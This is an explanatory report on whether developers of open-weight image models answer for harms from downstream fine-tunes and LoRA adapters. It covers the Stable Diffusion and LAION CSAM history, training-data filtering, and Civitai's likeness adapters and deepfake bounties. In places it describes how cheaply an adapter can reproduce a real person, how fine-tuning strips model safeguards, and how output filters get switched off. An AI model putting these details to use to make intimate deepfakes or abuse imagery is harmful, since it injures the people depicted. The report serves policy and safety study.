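# How far base-model developers answer for harms from downstream fine-tunes and adapters

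## Base models, fine-tunes, adapters and the parties who handle them

Many generative AI developers publish models that anyone can download, run on a private computer, train further and share in modified form. Most people who modify these models want something harmless, such as a drawing style or better results in a neglected language. Others want to make sexual images of real people without their consent (intimate deepfakes) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), modified versions of downloadable image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. Neither law nor industry practice has settled how far the organisation that trained the first model (the original developer) is responsible for this harm. Part of the difficulty is technical, because the original developer supplied nearly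 all the working parts of the harmful version but may never learn that it exists.

### Base models and open weights

A generative model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, store what it has learned. In the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pictures, texts or recordings, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The result is a base model, which is trained on broad data and can be used or adapted by others.

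Training a model on broad data gives it broad abilities, some of which the developer may not want. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that an image model that can draw both naked bodies and an identifiable person can combine the two.

Releasing a model with open weights means putting the file of learned numbers online for download. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) reserve the label "Open Weights AI" for models whose licence does not restrict use, and call a model "Weights Available AI" if its licence forbids certain uses. In everyday usage, both are called "open weights", which is reasonable here because anyone who downloads the file can technically do the same things with it under either licence. A company that does not release the weights can keep the model entirely to itself, offer it through an app, let other firms' software send it requests,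 or let customers fine-tune it on the company's own machines.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A hub such as Hugging Face can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual wrongdoers, but this doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites. The developer also can't force anyone to adopt a fix. If it publishes a safer version, users can keep the first, as many did when Stability AI released a filtered successor to its image generator Stable Diffusion.

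### Fine-tuning, and how an adapter works

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who trains a general image model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a new file as large as the original, and the training takes far more memory than running the model.

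Most people who customise image models take a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. A layer of a network takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a grid of weights, the matrix W, to produce its output. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a new task demands of W is simple, in the sense that a few independent patterns can express it. If so, there is no need to store a separate correction for every entry of W. Two thin matrices, B and A, will do, and their product BA serves as the correction:

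h = Wx + BAx

The modifier (the person or firm adapting the model) freezes W and trains only A and B on the new data. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base. In use, A reduces the input to a handful of numbers, B expands these back to full width, and the layer adds the result, in practice scaled by a constant, to W's output. The trained A and B from all the layers that received them make up the adapter.

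A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-16 adapter, matrix A is 16 by 4,096 and reduces the input to 16 numbers, while matrix B is 4,096 by 16. Each holds 65,536 values, so the adapter adds 131,072, or about 0.8% of the original count. At two bytes per value, the original matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and the adapter about a quarter of a megabyte.

The share in a whole model can be lower still, because modifiers often use a smaller rank or leave some matrices unadapted. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes how engineers taught an image model the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. They trained 4.67 million values out of a total of 11.9 billion, or about 0.04%. Training took 41 minutes on one consumer graphics card and used about 9 gigabytes of its memory, compared with an estimated 120 gigabytes for full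 fine-tuning. Some of that saving came from compressing the frozen base model, since LoRA needed 26 gigabytes without compression. Hawkins and colleagues report that an adapter that reproduces a particular person can be made with as few as 20 pictures in as little as 15 minutes.

Adapters also make the saved files smaller. Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each customised version of the language model GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred versions would then take about 354 gigabytes, for one base model and a hundred adapters, instead of 35,000. An adapter is therefore easy to email, host and re-upload after a hub deletes it.

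A small adapter file can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. In experiments on language models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that a well-configured LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It did worse when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, when the adapter left out important layers, and in some settings when training used large batches of examples. Image models may differ in detail, but a few dozen pictures of one subject are a very small dataset.

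An adapter cannot work without its base model, because it contains corrections to W but no copy of W. The usual software, described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, reads the base model's name from the adapter's settings file, loads that model and then applies the adapter. An adapter on a hub therefore normally identifies its base model and, through it, the developer. A modifier can also add BA to W and publish the sum. This merged model is as large as the original and runs without a separate download of the base model, but whoever shares it might not say where it came from. Fine-tunes, adapters and merges are all derivative models.

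These proportions don't settle who is to blame for a harmful derivative, since both sides can cite them. More than 99% of the derivative's weights may be the original developer's work, and the adapter is useless without them. But the remaining fraction may be what turned a general image generator into a tool for harming one woman.

### Who can see what, and who can stop it

Suppose a research group gathers hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. A company trains an image generator on them and releases the weights. Because the model draws nudity badly, a hobbyist trains an adapter on pornography and uploads it to a model hub with a bland description. A small business builds a website using the base model and the adapter, and advertises that it can undress anyone in a photograph. A man pays to use the site and uploads a holiday picture of a colleague, who finds out when the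 fake image circulates in the office.

| Party | Can see | Can do before the weights are out | Can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset maker | The pictures and captions | Screen them | Clean or withdraw the dataset, with no effect on models already trained |
| Original developer | Its training data and test results; later, derivatives that people publish | Filter data, test, add safeguards, delay or refuse release | Publish a safer version, ask hubs to delete derivatives |
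| Modifier | The new training pictures and their purpose, but often not the base model's data | Nothing | Choose what to teach the model and whether to share it |
| Model hub | The file, its description and sample images | Refuse to host the base model | Reject or delete uploads, ban accounts |
| App maker | Photographs, requests and results | Nothing | Block requests, close the service |
| User | The victim's photograph and the result | Nothing | Refrain |
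| Victim | Usually nothing until the image surfaces | Nothing | Demand removal, go to the police, sue |

The original developer has the most control before release, when it knows least about what others will do with the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, doubt that an original developer could foresee or prevent every dangerous modification. They add that a modifier may know too little about the base model to judge the risks of changing it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar split, in which developers know how their models fail but not how people will use them, while users are in the opposite position. The term "accountability horizon", from research on accountability, refers to how each party sees only a short way along the supply chain. *Position is Power* (2025) applies it to the hidden instructions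 that firms add to chatbots.

Developers who don't know about a particular harmful fine-tune have a weaker excuse when that kind of misuse is well known. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that developers foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced if they train a realistic video generator on sexual material, skip lasting safeguards and release the weights. A safety filter shipped with the model is not a lasting safeguard, because anyone running a private copy can switch it off. Kamachee and colleagues also read the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video generators and found none that mentioned testing a model after hostile fine-tuning. Some developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but only one replied to a request for details.

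The usual reply is that one careful developer changes little when careless ones have already released similar models. Policy researchers frame this as a question of marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. For a minor model released into a crowded field, that may be very little. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together produce a large increase. Kamachee and colleagues hold that making misuse take more effort deters some abusers even when it cannot stop the determined ones, and that developers and hubs should be the ones to do this because there are far fewer of them than modifiers.

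Hubs are closer to the harm, but they know less about the adapters they host than one might expect. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) observes that moderators rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions and chosen sample images. The hobbyist in the example has a strong reason to write an innocuous description. The paper proposes examining the adapter itself. BA responds strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others, so software can search for the prompts that trigger the strongest response without generating any images. It then generates images for a short list of those prompts, with and without the adapter, and compares them. For a suspected CSAM adapter, that last step could itself produce illegal images.

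### When the company keeps the weights

If the same man sends the photograph to a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the company receives both the picture and the request. It can refuse, suspend his account, fix the model for every user at once or shut it down. When OpenAI launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it filtered explicit pictures from the training data, screened prompts and outputs, and required users to register. Researchers got past some of these barriers, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the model on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

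This kind of control helps only if the company uses it. In late December 2025, users made sexualised images of real people with the image editor of Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at a rate of up to 7,751 an hour. xAI could have seen and blocked those requests, so its responsibility is easier to argue than that of a developer whose model runs on other people's computers.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the contrast between open and closed models is overdrawn, because many companies sell fine-tuning of closed models, and researchers have used that service to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo much as they did from the open-weight Llama 2. The paper is right about how fragile safeguards are, but the two cases still differ after the safeguards are removed, because a company can inspect and delete a derivative hosted on its own servers.

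### Four meanings of "answer for"

The colleague in the example could seek compensation from the original developer under civil law, claiming negligence or product liability. In product liability, a design defect is a built-in danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to the makers of defective software and components. A base model inside an undressing app looks much like a component. However, *The Open-Weight Paradox* places liability under the same directive on those who deploy modified models, which in the example means the app maker. Who is liable matters to the victim in practice, because an anonymous hobbyist or a short-lived web business may be impossible to find or have no money.

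Criminal guilt is a separate question. The state prosecutes, and guilt usually depends on what the accused knew or intended. The most obvious defendants are therefore the user, the app maker and perhaps the modifier. A developer that released a general-purpose model is much harder to convict, and Williams and colleagues describe the new offence in Britain's 2025 bill as concerning models that someone has optimised to create CSAM.

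Regulatory duties apply before anyone is hurt, so a regulator can act on a breach even if there is no victim. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the riskiest models must also test them and secure them against intrusion. A developer that has met every duty may still face a claim for damages. Such rules must also define what lawyers call substantial modification, a change to a system large enough that the duties pass to the modifier. Williams and colleagues expect that lawmakers will have to make original developers guard against dangerous modifications, and would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

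The last category is norms without legal force, which include voluntary guidance, published safety promises and shared ideas of what a developer should test before release. Breaking them damages a developer's reputation and may lose it customers, though a court may also later treat them as evidence of what reasonable care looks like. Licence terms that forbid intimate deepfakes are hard to place in this category because they are formally legal terms, but Kamachee and colleagues call them effectively unenforceable once anyone can download the weights. A developer's internal review boards similarly have no authority over the people who fine-tune, host or redeploy the model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework leaves open who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

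## Stable Diffusion: abuse images in the training data, a filtered successor and a withdrawn model

A base model can have more than one original developer. The London start-up Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, but others had done much of the work. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* named two project leaders, Patrick Esser of Runway, a New York company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich. The model grew out of earlier research by Runway and CompVis, Rombach's university group. Stability AI added its own team and a cluster of 4,000 specialised chips. The model ran on a good home graphics card and drew near-photographic pictures from written descriptions, the first freely downloadable model to do this well.

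### What went out in 2022

The training pictures came through LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION. It contains about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, with their captions, and anyone training on it has to download the pictures. Stability AI helped pay for the dataset, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). LAION's software also gave each picture a score between 0 and 1, called p_unsafe, for how likely it was to be pornographic or otherwise unsuitable, so a developer could drop most of the pornography by setting a limit on that score. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers filtered the pictures for the first versions by size, attractiveness and lack of watermarks.

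The same card warns that LAION-5B contains adult material and is "not fit for product use" without further safety measures. Its list of forbidden uses is taken from another image generator's card. The entries closest to covering intimate deepfakes are impersonating people without their consent and "sexual content without consent of the people who might see it". The second protects the viewer rather than the person pictured.

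Stability AI took two precautions at the public release. It chose a licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, that allowed commercial use, made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and required anyone who redistributed the model to include the same terms. It also added to the software package a classifier that checked finished pictures and removed unwanted ones. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they could readily adjust this classifier, which was a separate program and did not change the model. More than 10,000 people had tried the model before release and were making 1.7 million pictures a day, but Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that anyone had tested it for intimate deepfakes.

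Early abusers mostly targeted celebrities, whose faces the model had seen in training. Within weeks, in September 2022, a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth became available that could teach the model a new face from three to five photographs. Hobbyists soon published versions retrained on pornography, along with simple programs for running them. Abusers could then target someone using a few pictures from a school yearbook. Kamachee and colleagues write that the main American hotline for child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those figures cover all generators and include things like grooming guides, so they don't measure what Stable Diffusion alone contributed.

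In October 2022 Runway uploaded version 1.5 to Hugging Face without Stability AI's agreement. Stability AI called the upload a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to remove it. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, opened a public thread about the request, titled *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied there that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion, and thanked Stability AI for a "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew the request. Fourteen months later, when version 1.5 was in the news over abuse images in its training data, a Stability AI spokesperson told 404 Media that Runway had released it, "not Stability AI".

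Both of Stability AI's positions may be correct, since a company can have rights in a model it didn't publish. But they are in tension, and they leave a person harmed by a version 1.5 derivative with no obvious original developer to pursue. The 2026 class action against Stability AI builds on this history.

### Searching for abuse images without looking at them

American law forbids researchers to search for or view CSAM, even to check a dataset. For years, people who worked with LAION's data had told each other about bad material in it, but nobody had measured how much there was. After the researcher Alex Champandard noticed a caption in LAION-5B that seemed to describe child abuse, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and found none.

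Champandard passed the caption on to David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several detection methods so that nobody at Stanford had to view the pictures. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained the order of work:

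1. Thiel took the links that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches a picture, reduces it to a fingerprint and compares that with the fingerprints of known CSAM. Resizing or light editing does not defeat this kind of fingerprint, called a perceptual hash.
2. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully look at such pictures. They sorted out false alarms and pictures of people whose age they couldn't judge.
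3. LAION-5B comes with a list of numbers for each picture that represents its content, so pictures of similar things have similar numbers. Thiel searched for the nearest neighbours of each confirmed picture and sent those to PhotoDNA as well. In one segment of the dataset, MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports, 27 matches led to 2,773 neighbours.
4. For pictures that no one had catalogued before, Thiel used a classifier built by Thorn, a child-safety charity, and had C3P check the highest scores.
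5. Finally, Thiel compared LAION's exact fingerprints (cryptographic hashes) with a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American hotline. An exact fingerprint fails if a single pixel changes, but comparing two lists is very fast.

Speed mattered because PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second, at which rate the whole index would have taken some 37 years.

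The search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. Thiel regarded these figures as undercounts. About 30% of the links checked no longer worked, and the dead links may well have included more abuse material than average, since hosts remove it. Thiel told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the study found.

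Even so, 1,008 links are about one in 5.8 million. It is not clear that so few pictures could teach a model much, and Thiel did not claim that they drove its behaviour. According to the study, as quoted by 404 Media, their presence doesn't necessarily have a drastic influence beyond the model's ability to combine the separately learned concepts of sexual activity and children. Thiel thought the pictures probably had some influence, and was especially worried about those that occur many times in the data, because repetition can teach a model to reproduce a particular victim.

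It is also uncertain how many of the abuse images were used to train Stable Diffusion. According to CompVis, the first stage of training took 237,000 steps of 2,048 pictures each. That is 485 million pictures, roughly a fifth of the English-language part of LAION-5B. Later stages used smaller selections repeatedly. When LAION checked its index against Thiel's fingerprints in 2024, 788 of the 1,714 matches were in the English part. The model may therefore have been trained on only a fraction of the pictures Thiel found, plus an unknown number that had disappeared from the web by 2023.

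What a developer owes depends more on the combination of concepts a model learns than on the number of illegal pictures in its training data, which was 1,008 in this case. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset by checking it against the hotlines' lists, had it consulted a child-safety organisation first. That check alone would not discharge a developer's duty, because a model trained without abuse images could still learn adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children, and version 1.x learned both. Thorn's 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body, gives both facts as reasons for calling version 1.5 a uniquely high risk, and adds that offenders still used its derivatives more than any other tool.

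### LAION's warnings and its cleaned dataset

LAION knew before it published LAION-5B that the dataset might contain illegal material. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's chat server how it dealt with such material, and its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, answered that the team had tried to remove such things but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, the month of Stable Diffusion's release, a user reported a LAION-5B entry that appeared to relate to paedophilia. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

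Developers also had warnings. An article in the AI Incident Database credits earlier work by Abeba Birhane and other researchers as the groundwork for Thiel's study. Google trained its first Imagen model partly on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, then audited the data and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that Google decided in 2022 not to release the model. The audit shows that a developer working at the same time could examine this kind of data and conclude that a model trained on it was unfit for the public, though it doesn't show that anyone at Stability AI or Runway knew of CSAM in LAION-5B.

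LAION learned of Stanford's findings from a journalist and withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published them. It later complained (LAION, 2024) that Stanford had known for weeks or months and should have told it first, so that it could act sooner. The complaint is fair by the usual norms for reporting security problems, but the seven months LAION took to deal with the 2022 report weaken it.

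Thousands of people had copies of the old index, so if LAION had deleted only the illegal links, anyone could have listed them by comparing the two versions. C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known pictures and links. Together with Thiel's, these matched 2,236 links in LAION-5B. LAION removed them along with tens of millions of harmless or merely pornographic entries, to hide which ones were illegal. In August 2024 it published two cleaned versions. The stricter one leaves out every entry with a p_unsafe score above 0.45, or about 3% of the original.

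LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says it refutes estimates of many thousands. But LAION compared exact fingerprints, which miss resized copies, and could find only pictures already on somebody's list, so the true number could be higher even if LAION made no error. Thiel's two-to-five-times figure also included unlisted pictures, but it was a guess.

None of this changed the models that had already been trained. Before the study, Thiel had hoped to solve the problem by finding the images and removing them from the dataset, but by the end thought that most of the harm lay in the models. After the cleaned version came out, Thiel praised LAION's work and called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn next, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

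### The withdrawal of version 1.5

Version 1.5 remained on Hugging Face for eight months after the study. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that users downloaded it more than six million times in the month before it disappeared, more than any other image generator there. During reporting for the article, Hugging Face, Civitai and Runway were asked why anyone could still download the model. It was gone from Hugging Face by the end of August 2024.

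Hugging Face told *IEEE Spectrum* that it had not removed the model. Runway had removed it, and described this to reporters as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained, without mentioning child abuse images. The *IEEE Spectrum* article suggests that its writers' questions prompted the removal, which the timing supports but doesn't prove. Whatever the reason, Runway's explanation gave other hubs and users no cause to delete their copies.

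IEEE Spectrum found Stable Diffusion 1.5 still on Civitai, with hundreds of derivatives. Eight months after Thiel's study had made news around the world, a Civitai spokesperson said that the company did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only on evidence of misuse. Users also put the model back on Hugging Face. In August 2026 at least one copy there carried a notice that the original was deprecated, and the uploader of another gave "technical & accessibility reasons" for keeping it. Version 1.1, an earlier model in the same line with the same kind of training data, had stayed on Hugging Face throughout, with about 69,000 downloads a month in 2026.

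Withdrawing the model could not remove private copies, but a model hub can identify an unaltered copy by its hash as easily as a hotline identifies a known abuse image. In 2023, Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn told O'Brien and Hadero that the industry should do this for models that people misuse, and that nobody was doing it yet.

The removal did hurt legitimate users. Many harmless adapters need version 1.5 to run, and Thiel told Hendrix that researchers still had to study how the model was made and how its data affected it. A hub could give vetted researchers access, but people who use the harmless adapters would have to move to another base model and retrain them.

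### Taking the pornography out

In November 2022, more than a year before the Stanford study, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, this time filtering sexual pictures out of the training data. Fortune (2022) reported that its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic pictures, because a model that could make both was a recipe for disaster. Thiel described the same combination of concepts a year later. Stability AI therefore understood by November 2022 why version 1.x was dangerous, though that doesn't establish what it understood in August.

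Cretu and seven co-authors (2025) examined the option that Mostaque rejected, removing images of children from the training data. They showed that current detectors cannot find every child in a large dataset. To study the effect of the missed images without making anything illegal, they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM. Even when only a small percentage of the images of children stayed in the training data, people needed just a few more attempts to generate the forbidden picture than they did with an unfiltered model. This makes Mostaque's choice look sensible. Removing every child would also damage a general-purpose model more than removing pornography does, because children appear in the background of all kinds of photographs.

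Version 2.0 was trained only on pictures with a p_unsafe score below 0.1, a limit that Microsoft's catalogue entry describes as conservative. LAION reported that the great majority of the links to known CSAM in its index scored above 0.99, so the filter would have excluded nearly all of them without anyone having to identify them as CSAM. It also excluded many ordinary pictures of people, possibly including swimmers and sunbathers. According to Weights & Biases, this made version 2.0 bad at drawing people, clothed or not.

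Some users complained about the bad anatomy and others about censorship. According to The Decoder, Mostaque replied that anyone who wanted sexual content could add it by fine-tuning. Within two weeks, Stability AI gave way. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced that the company had listened to its users and trained version 2.0 further with a less aggressive filter. The new limit was 0.98, according to Hugging Face's page for one edition of the model, so the filter removed only the pictures the software was almost certain about. "Version 2" therefore covers two models with very different filters, and a comparison that treats them as one overlooks this difference.

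### Three generations on Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues use Stable Diffusion as their main real-world evidence that filtering works. For each generation, they counted the derivatives labelled as sexual content on Civitai, the hub that specialises in image models, and they give the ratio of sexual to non-sexual derivatives. The third generation, SDXL, is a larger model that Stability AI released in 2023. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

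| Base model | Sexual derivatives | Ratio, sexual to non-sexual | Non-sexual derivatives (implied) | Sexual share of all derivatives (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 | 41% |

From version 1.x to version 2.x, the number of sexual derivatives fell by a factor of 199, a drop of about 37,000. Nearly all of that drop occurred because hardly anyone built anything on version 2, so it cannot all be credited to the filter. Non-sexual derivatives also fell, by a factor of about 81, and the ratio of sexual to non-sexual derivatives fell only about 2.5-fold. If that ratio had stayed the same, version 2's 930 non-sexual derivatives would have come with about 460 sexual ones, rather than 186.

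The same caution applies to another of their comparisons. Searches for sexual pictures on Civitai returned more than 179,000 results for version 1.x and 128 for version 2.x, but a model that few people use will produce few pictures of any kind.

The filter was one reason people avoided version 2. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who said that others had abandoned the model because it could not make sexual content. If the people who left took their harmless projects elsewhere too, the filter caused some of the 81-fold fall, and the 2.5-fold figure understates its effect. But Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a written prompt into numbers the image model can use. After the release, users found that prompts naming a favourite artist no longer worked as before and that pictures of celebrities came out worse. Adapters made for version 1 also did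 not fit version 2, so anyone who switched had to give up a growing library of them. With so many changes at once, Civitai's totals can't show how much each contributed.

The ratio is a better guide than the count because a model's general unpopularity affects the numerator and denominator alike. But people who cared most about sexual content had the most reason to stay with version 1, which would lower version 2's ratio even if the filter made fine-tuning no harder. Version 2.1's loose filter probably restored some of the ability to produce sexual content, so a consistently strict filter might have lowered the ratio further. The counts also include drawn characters and pictures of consenting or imaginary adults. Kamachee and colleagues have to assume that abuse rises and falls with sexual content in general, because they could hardly have counted the abusive models directly without breaking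 the law.

SDXL is the harder case for relying on filtering because its ratio is the highest of the three. Stability AI told reporters in December 2023, months after SDXL came out, that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and that its filters kept unsafe content from reaching the models. If this holds for SDXL's training data, modifiers put back what the company had removed, in 19,000 models, once they had a base model they liked. But Stability AI did not publish the filtering limit it used, and a loose filter like version 2.1's would explain the figure just as well. The Civitai community may also have changed between 2022 and 2025.

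The three generations of Stable Diffusion modestly support filtering. They are consistent with a strict filter making sexual fine-tuning less attractive, perhaps by half or more. They don't show that a filter makes such fine-tuning technically difficult. Showing that would take a controlled experiment like those researchers have since run on language models.

### When a similar model is already out

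The users who defended Runway's upload of version 1.5 in October 2022 thought that filtering was pointless. One argued in the thread julien-c had opened that it was too late to restrict the model because version 1.4 was already public. The user thought it made more sense to detect and prosecute abuse than to limit what everybody could draw, and predicted that people would refuse to upgrade to a restricted version. That prediction came true within weeks. Another user pointed to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had held back in 2019 until outsiders made their own.

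Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and give several replies. One is that extra effort deters casual abusers. They cite research on online piracy, which found that legal sales rose by 11 to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies. Many people who make intimate deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who might give up as easily as casual pirates.

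The comparison with piracy supports restraint by developers less than it seems to. A would-be pirate can buy the film instead, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. The piracy studies also dealt with search engines, which nearly everyone used to look for the films. A hub like Civitai is in a similar position, but one developer among many is only if its model is the one people want.

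Their second reply is that the first widely available tools shape what users expect and what other people build, so early choices have effects long after better options exist. Stable Diffusion's history supports this. Version 2.0 arrived only three months after the first public release, but by then users were already accustomed to version 1.x and had the beginnings of a library of add-ons. Thiel told Hendrix at the end of 2023 that there were probably thousands of models based on version 1.5.

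This reply also means that the objection fails outright for the August 2022 release, when no comparable model was available for download. DALL-E 2 ran only on OpenAI's servers, and the older free programs needed expertise and produced artificial-looking pictures. Stability AI and its partners could not have argued then that the damage was already done, because theirs was the release that later developers would cite to make that argument. Someone else might have published an unfiltered model soon afterwards, as happened with GPT-2, but even a few months' delay would have given schools, hotlines and legislators some time to prepare.

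By November 2022 the objection was much stronger, and version 2.0 probably prevented little abuse. But the objection weakens with each big improvement in model quality. Many modifiers moved from version 1.x to SDXL because it produced better images, and they had to add whatever its developer had left out or do without it. The developer of the best available model therefore has more influence than the objection implies, as long as its model stays ahead.

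Alibaba says in its technical report for Wan 2.1, a video generator, that it filtered inappropriate content from all the training data, but it doesn't say how strictly. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for ten open-weight video generators, the Wan 2 family accounted for 16% of the results in general forums and 40% of those in sexual ones.

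## Civitai and Hugging Face: removing adapters made to depict real people

After releasing a model, its developer can do little about a harmful adapter except ask the hub hosting it to delete it. For image models, the main hubs are Civitai and Hugging Face. Until May 2025, Civitai openly hosted tens of thousands of likeness adapters, which modifiers train to reproduce one real person's appearance. Even if a likeness adapter contains nothing sexual, anyone who runs it with a model that can generate nudity can make any number of intimate deepfakes of that person.

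### Sharing, tips and bounties

Civitai opened in November 2022. Two years later it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). It worked much like a social network. Uploaders gave each adapter a name, tags and sample pictures, and other users could tip them in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost a dollar per thousand units. The site also had a leaderboard for makers of celebrity adapters, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025).

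Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", and anyone could ask the site to remove their likeness. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that the rule applied to the pictures on the site, not to what an adapter could produce. An uploader who chose clean sample pictures could keep an adapter online even if its description strongly implied a sexual purpose.

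Civitai enforced its rules on children more strictly. Hawkins and colleagues found no models advertised for photorealistic pictures of minors, though they checked only names and descriptions. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. Wagner and Cetinic read the training captions stored inside popular adapter files. About 5.6% of the files with readable captions contained terms that usually refer to sexualised minors, often in drawn styles. A hub could run the same check on every upload, although an uploader can delete the captions first.

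In autumn 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which let users offer Buzz for a model or picture made to order. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that at least one bounty was for a private person with almost no public presence online. An Instagram influencer who was the subject of another bounty said, "I don't know what measures I could take".

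Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to sort them by theme, and one person checked every request that seemed to involve a real individual. They confirmed 323 such requests, 289 of them for women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but that is probably an undercount. The language model rejected very explicit pictures, and the team gave it only the titles and descriptions of bounties that Civitai had rated as adult, so it would have missed any of those that identified their target only in a picture.

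The average reward was about five or six dollars, not counting private payments. About 62% of all bounties asked for an adapter instead of a finished picture, so the buyer received a tool they could use and share indefinitely.

Civitai was supposed to mark bounties (user requests) for depictions of real people with a notice that only non-sexual pictures were allowed. The notice was missing from 10 of the 24 openly sexual bounties, compared with about one in seven of the others. In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some on the site when they wrote their paper.

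### Counting the adapters

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's public API to list every model whose uploader had tagged it as depicting a celebrity. At the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with 14.9 million downloads in total. At least 80% were LoRA adapters. Not all the people depicted were famous. More than 1,000 models carried Instagram tags, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers.

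Uploading was more concentrated than downloading. One account had posted 975 of the models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one. The hundred most popular models accounted for just under 10% of downloads. Banning the busiest uploaders would therefore have slowed the supply of new models, but deleting the most popular models would have left most downloads unaffected.

Wagner and Cetinic reached nearly the same number by a different method. In data on 231,252 models and 40.6 million pictures, they counted 33,804 adapters that carried a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records, about 15% of all adapters. Civitai therefore had a machine-readable list of likeness adapters well before it decided to delete them. The researchers used three language models to identify the people depicted, kept only the cases where the models agreed, and compiled a list of 8,243 individuals.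 Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men.

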